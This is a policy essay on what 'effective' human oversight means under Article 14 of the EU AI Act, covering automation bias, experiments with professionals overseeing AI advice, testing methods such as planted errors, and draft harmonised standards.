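Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but the Act does not define the word. Suppose the benefits agency gives its officials a clear screen, an override button and a day's training, and they still accept every wrong recommendation. The provider could argue that it had enabled effective oversight, while a refused claimant could argue that there had been none.

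### What an effective overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition based on the aim in Article 14(2), reducing risk. They concluded that an overseer must meet four conditions to reduce risk: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that someone can disregard the ranking and report the problem to the provider. Article 14 covers this condition well on paper, through the powers to override and stop the system, but an employer can take these powers away in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received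 different levels of support. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that advisers could formally override the algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. Article 14 addresses this by requiring that overseers be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output. But Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) does not mention the input. If the benefits software takes a claimant's income from an outdated register, an official who fully understands the score can still miss the mistake.

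Self-control means that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. An overseer who hasn't slept or whose job is too dull may lack it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles for so long without incident that their mind wanders. Article 14 does not mention shift lengths or workloads. Its closest provision is the one on automation bias.

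The overseer must also want to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software could have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires, and still use the override to mark down applicants of colour whom the software ranked highly. Sterz and colleagues find little in Article 14 about intentions, though they think the Act's fines encourage people to comply. That seems optimistic, because the fines fall on providers and deployers and would affect an individual overseer only indirectly.

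Unsuitable intentions can also come from the employer. The EDPS reports that staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme could in theory have stopped faulty debt notices, but that many processed them without proper review because management set volume targets.

Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An official who has four minutes per file and can't see the input data is therefore not fully responsible for missing an error, even if their name is on the decision. This helps with Enqvist's question of who must oversee, because it distinguishes the person who holds the role from the people who determine whether anyone could perform it.

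The definition has two limits. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough for a given use, so a judge would know which questions to ask but not how much effectiveness to require. They also focus on risk and set aside other aims, such as autonomy. Enqvist took a wider view of human-centred technology, writing in a passage they quote that it also aims to "safeguard individual rights and increase human well-being".

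### Automation bias

Automation bias leaves overseers less informed because they stop looking for information that might contradict the machine. This bias is most likely when the machine is reliable, since it then makes sense for overseers to focus on other things. As the software improves, they can therefore become worse at catching the errors that remain.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14, which mentions automation bias, appears to be the first EU legal rule to name a cognitive bias. They found no explanation in the legislative history for why it names no others. People also show algorithm aversion, trusting an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. An official with this tendency might override correct recommendations and refuse people who qualify.

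Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that this duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones, because the bias arises when the deployer's staff use the system. Psychologists link it to tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty and screen design. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but not how many files an official has to review.

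Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a sentence about over-reliance in the provider's manual is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and measures to raise awareness therefore have to work. They also argue that a deployer must address automation bias where the deployer controls its causes, since Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent, trained overseers and support them. This is plausible, but a deployer could contest it because Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

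Their argument supports and extends Enqvist's warning about providers. Even a fully trustworthy provider could not prevent the bias, because it does not run the office.

Proving the bias in a particular case is also hard. An official who accepts a wrong refusal may have deferred to the software, or may have read the file carefully and made the same mistake. One decision rarely shows which happened, and recreating the whole process as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records. Time stamps might show that the official spent eight seconds on the file.

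Sometimes nobody knows what the right decision was. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider of hiring software treats a selection as fair if the rate for a minority group is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the test. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer could reasonably decide that nothing was wrong. EU discrimination law would not bind the overseer to the provider's threshold. If experts disagree about whether the output was unfair, it is hard to show that automation bias made the overseer accept it.

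### Experiments with professionals

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a large experiment on whether people correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could return money that someone had lent them. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models used neither characteristic.

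Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each made twelve choices between two applicants. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. Those with advice could see how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before choosing, 60% of participants said they preferred German applicants, though Italians tended to favour Italians. Participants' choices reflected their own preferences about as much with AI advice as without it.

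According to an earlier notice from the EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the same research service, the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", which sounds like the opposite of automation bias. Gaudeul and colleagues describe people doing both: they drifted towards the discriminatory model's choices, and they overrode the fair model when it conflicted with their own prejudices.

These participants had much of what Article 14(4) requires: an explanation, a warning and complete freedom to reject the advice. But they lacked a strong reason to look for discrimination. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and the generic models predicted performance more accurately (about 91–92%, compared with 84.5% for the fair models). In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two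 conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the advice.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that oversight can fail when incentives work against it, as they probably do in many companies. It is weaker evidence about officials whose main job is to find discrimination. The experiment's task of adding up numbers also represents a career poorly, and no participant lost a real job.

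The EDPS describes a smaller experiment from 2023 that dealt with plain errors. In it, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Radiologists may still do no worse with AI overall, since correct suggestions may help them more often. But the result matters for oversight because an overseer is there for the cases in which the system is wrong.

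Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, also described by the EDPS, wrong advice on antidepressants lowered accuracy when it came with a simple, easily understood explanation. Other research that the EDPS cites found that explanations can reduce over-reliance on difficult tasks. A provider can't assume that an interpretation tool will help just because users like it.

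Sterz and colleagues also cite more encouraging studies, including some in which people caught automated errors and others in which practice with deliberate errors made people better at noticing them. It also seems to help if people form their own view before they see the system's output, although they like systems designed this way less. The evidence on fairness is thinner. In hiring, studies that compare human, AI and AI-assisted decisions "remain scarce", according to Kaya and Bogers (2026).

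### Checklists or experiments

Oversight works in some settings and fails in others, so someone has to check whether it works in each case. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between checklists and experiments. With a checklist, an auditor might check whether the overseer has learned about automation bias and had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. The auditor could complete it in an afternoon. But Gaudeul and colleagues' generic group would have scored well on a checklist covering warnings, explanations and the freedom to disagree.

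In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record how many bad outputs they notice and whether they correct them properly. This requires people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not apply to other offices. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, since the software and the staff both change.

At the benefits agency, measuring how well officials catch errors would take many test claims. If an official catches six of ten planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88% (a 95% confidence interval). If the officials as a group catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%, but the group's rate is weak evidence about any one official. If one claim in ten contains a planted error, a test with 100 errors requires 1,000 claims, or about 67 hours of reading at four minutes each.

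People pay less attention when errors are rare, so this test may overstate how many errors the officials would catch in real claims. If only one claim in a hundred contained an error, the test would take 10,000 claims and about 667 hours, while the officials spend only 400 hours a month on real claims. The agency would also have to count how often the officials overrode correct recommendations, because an official who rejected every recommendation would catch every error.

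Planted errors work well for testing whether overseers catch a misread income figure. They work less well for unfairness, because fairness has several definitions that a system cannot always satisfy at once. For some risks, there is no clear right answer for either method to test against.

Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and running an experiment where it leaves doubt. This is sensible, but it would leave the most worrying offices untested: those where the checklist leaves no doubt and officials still miss the errors. It would be safer to also test some offices at random, and to always test where a mistake could do serious harm. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant".

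### Official guidance and the draft standard

Spain's agency for supervising AI, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode in a non-binding guide. In this mode, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In one example, a system for granting aid proposes an amount out of line with a family's income and needs. The provider would build the mode, and the deployer would use it before launch and in staff training.

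This is a good idea because the provider pays for the tool once and each deployer can test its own staff. The documentation is its weak point, because AESIA's guide lists 32 items that providers and deployers can document, including manuals that describe the forced-error mode, but none is a record of how many errors the staff caught.

AESIA would confine the mode to test environments, since a planted error in live use could cause a real error. The EDPS is more open to testing people at work. It cites airport security, where software adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. An agency could do the same if its software intercepted every planted refusal before a letter went out. This would test officials when they are as tired and rushed as usual.

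AESIA also usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, which goes further than Article 14. Checking each action first is safer than reversing mistakes afterwards, but it does not remove automation bias, since the radiologists showed that bias even though they looked at every image.

The EDPS wants outside auditors to examine how much people depend on a system. One audit found that Spanish police followed a tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence in 95% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret alone. If the tool was right 95% of the time, perfect overseers would have agreed with it that often, but so might officers who overrode it at random. An auditor needs to know whether the 5% of assessments that officers changed were the ones the tool got wrong. The EDPS has called for standard measures of how well oversight works.

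A harmonised standard could supply them. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write one on human oversight, but it is still a draft. In December 2025, AESIA still listed human oversight as part of a joint draft with record-keeping and transparency. Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), says a separate project was approved on 11 March 2026. The German standards institute, DIN, published the resulting draft on 7 August as Part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October.

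A provider that follows the draft oversight standard gets no presumption of compliance until the Commission cites a finished version in the EU's Official Journal. The quality-management standard reached the same consultation stage on 30 October 2025, and CEN-CENELEC's entry for *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) gives its publication date as 31 January 2027, 15 months later. At that pace, the oversight standard would be published around November 2027, weeks before the duties start to apply to Annex III uses. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), an international draft, has also gone out for comment, but it is not one of the harmonised standards.

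The German draft's table of contents lists awareness of automation bias and testing for it as separate entries, so the drafters seem to want more than a warning in a manual. Other entries cover reaction times, overload, and limits on the risk that remains when a provider leaves measures to the deployer. The draft also divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, a distinction that Article 14 does not make.

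But DIN describes the standard as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. If the provider tests for automation bias with well-rested volunteers in its own lab, the results may be a poor guide to how the agency's officials behave. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standard to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, and would ideally hold deployers to it as well. Referring to current research would keep the standard up to date, but the research is so unsettled that each side in a dispute could find a study to support its position.

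### Rival remedies

Hirvonen and Westerling would rely less on the overseer and more on quality management. The Joint Research Centre's experiment partly supports them, since the fair model reduced gender bias without anyone having to spot it. But the bias over nationality persisted because the people making the choices had their own preferences. Quality management would have to cover how staff use the system as well as how the provider builds it. It is also poor at catching individual errors, such as a misread medical certificate. This remedy departs furthest from Enqvist because it relies on the provider's own procedures.

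Laux would keep the overseers but subject them to checks, applying to them the caution that Enqvist applied to providers. Laux calls this institutionalised distrust, an idea from democratic theory that institutions should assume the people in them may be wrong, biased or self-interested. The EDPS summarises the proposal as six principles, under which organisations would have to justify using a system, limit or rotate terms of oversight, involve several people in decisions, keep mandates narrow, answer in court and publish how oversight works, including test results.

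The checks would cost money, because a second reading of every claim would take the benefits agency another 400 hours a month. Frequent rotation would remove people just as they learned the system's faults, and a second reader may share the first one's assumptions. The EDPS cites research suggesting that institutionalised distrust may fail where the organisation's own norms are biased, and Laux accepts that it would not remove all risk from AI systems.

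Green, whose review of 41 policy documents Sterz and colleagues discuss, wants evidence that people can oversee a system before the law depends on them to do it. The economist Johannes Walter has proposed testing human oversight empirically under the AI Act. Testing is the most convincing of the remedies because it could also show whether a second reader or a better quality-management procedure makes any difference. It fits Enqvist's warning too, since measuring the detection rate leaves less to take on trust.

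If the provider ran the test and chose the planted errors, the participants and the pass mark, it would again be checking its own work. The agency could instead test its own officials, using some errors that the provider had not chosen, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. It would also need to plan what to do if the officials did badly. If they missed half the wrong refusals even with more time and training, the agency should stop using the software for those decisions.
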